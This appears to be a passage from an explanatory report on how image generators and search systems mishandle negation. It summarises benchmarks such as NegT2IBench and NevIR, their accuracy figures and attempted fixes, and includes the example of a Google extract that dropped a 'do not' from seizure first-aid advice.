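*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". An image counted as correct only if it contained the cup, so a generator could not succeed by leaving it out. Nine of the eleven set-ups tested did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. Nine of the ten colours in the test would satisfy "non-red", so choosing a colour at random would usually have been right, and the word "red" evidently led generators to make the cup red. Accuracy hardly changed for statements about whether two things were near each other (45.8% and 43.2%).

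Some generators use CLIP to encode the prompt. When Elfatairy and colleagues replaced CLIP in an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a version trained on negation, the generator's overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Better text vectors alone were not enough to fix the failures, perhaps because the rest of the generator had never learned to use them.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products alongside open image generators: OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Midjourney v7. The prompts came in pairs, such as a jungle clearing with a tiger and one without. The score is how strongly the tiger appears in the first image minus how strongly it appears in the second, so a perfect generator would score 1. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored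 0.093 and three open generators averaged 0.027. Gemini had a similar lead over the open generators, but Midjourney did no better than they did.

These scores are unreliable because they come from automatic detectors, which agreed with people only slightly more often than chance would predict. The human judgements are better evidence, though they cover only two open generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. People saw the negated thing or property in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it. They judged 6.2% of the pairs fully successful, compared with 0.5% for the detectors. Almost no pairs were reversed, which would mean, for example, that the tiger appeared only when the prompt said it was absent.

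A language model wrote all of Gautam and colleagues' prompts, and many don't resemble real requests. For example, someone who wants a picture of an empty rural highway has no reason to mention an ambulance. The prompts that added "without" are more realistic, but FLUX-dev did badly on those too.

### Searching for flowers other than tulips

Someone who asks "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" does not want a page about tulips. Many search systems compare the query's vector with document vectors that they computed in advance. The word "tulips" moves the query's vector closer to those of pages about tulips, and "besides" may do little to counter this. Computing document vectors in advance lets these systems search millions of pages quickly, but they must represent each page without taking into account what the user wants to exclude.

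*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested how search systems handle negation, using 2,556 pairs of nearly identical documents. In one pair, the first document says that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that it did so throughout both countries. Each pair has two queries, one for each document, and a system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking would succeed on 25% of pairs. Many systems did worse than this because a system that always prefers the same document in a pair gets one query right and the other wrong, and so gets no credit.

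van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, obtained nearly the same scores for the original systems and added newer ones. The table gives the best result of each type.

| How the system ranks documents | Original study | Newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compares one vector for the query with one for the document | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| Reads the query and document together | 50.6% | 65.2% |
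| Asks a general language model to order the documents | not tested | 77.3% |

The 39.0% was an exception. OpenAI's larger commercial text-embedding-3 model scored 22.6%, still below chance. The best result came from o3-mini, a reasoning model, but running such a model on every page would be far too slow, so it can only reorder a short list that a faster system found. Three people scored 100%, though on only ten examples each.

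Training on NevIR raised scores to about 50% for a system that compares single vectors and about 75% for one that processes both texts together. Only one of the four systems also improved on ExcluIR, a separate set of queries like the one about tulips. Training can damage ordinary search, although van den Elsen and colleagues avoided much of the damage by choosing a version of the model that did well on both negation and search.

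*NSFL* (2026) improves results without further training by doubling each document's score for the negated query and subtracting its score for the same query without the negation. This is the formula behind ALiT, the training method of Yoon and colleagues, with β set to 2. It raised NevIR scores by 19% to 25%, which suggests that the vectors encode the negation, but too weakly. NevIR supplies the query without the negation, but a real search system would have to work it out first. *CoDeR* (2026) also reports that penalising documents that break the user's condition moves them down the results, whereas rewriting the query leaves them near the top.

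### How often does this happen?

The number of errors in ordinary use depends on how often a negation changes the correct response and how often the system then gets it wrong. These tests estimate only the second, using prompts designed to be difficult. Van den Elsen and colleagues cite estimates that 9% to 32% of sentences in English text collections contain a negation, but a system can often ignore the negation and still respond correctly. They also note that MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries, contains very little negation. This suggests that such errors are uncommon in search, unless people have stopped using words like "without" because search engines handle them badly.

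Harm also depends on whether anyone notices the error. A customer can see an unwanted dog in a picture and ask for a new picture, but may not realise that a search has missed the right page. None of these studies measured harm, and Elkins and Chun state that their examples are not incidents from systems in use.

The Google result shows how serious a single error could be. Weller and colleagues reproduce a screenshot of a Google search for what to do after a seizure. Google displayed a list of actions from a University of Utah health page, including holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The page had listed these as things not to do. Google had found a suitable page but left the "do not" out of the extract, a mistake that a ranking test such as NevIR would not detect. Weller and colleagues do not report how many people saw the advice or whether anyone followed it.
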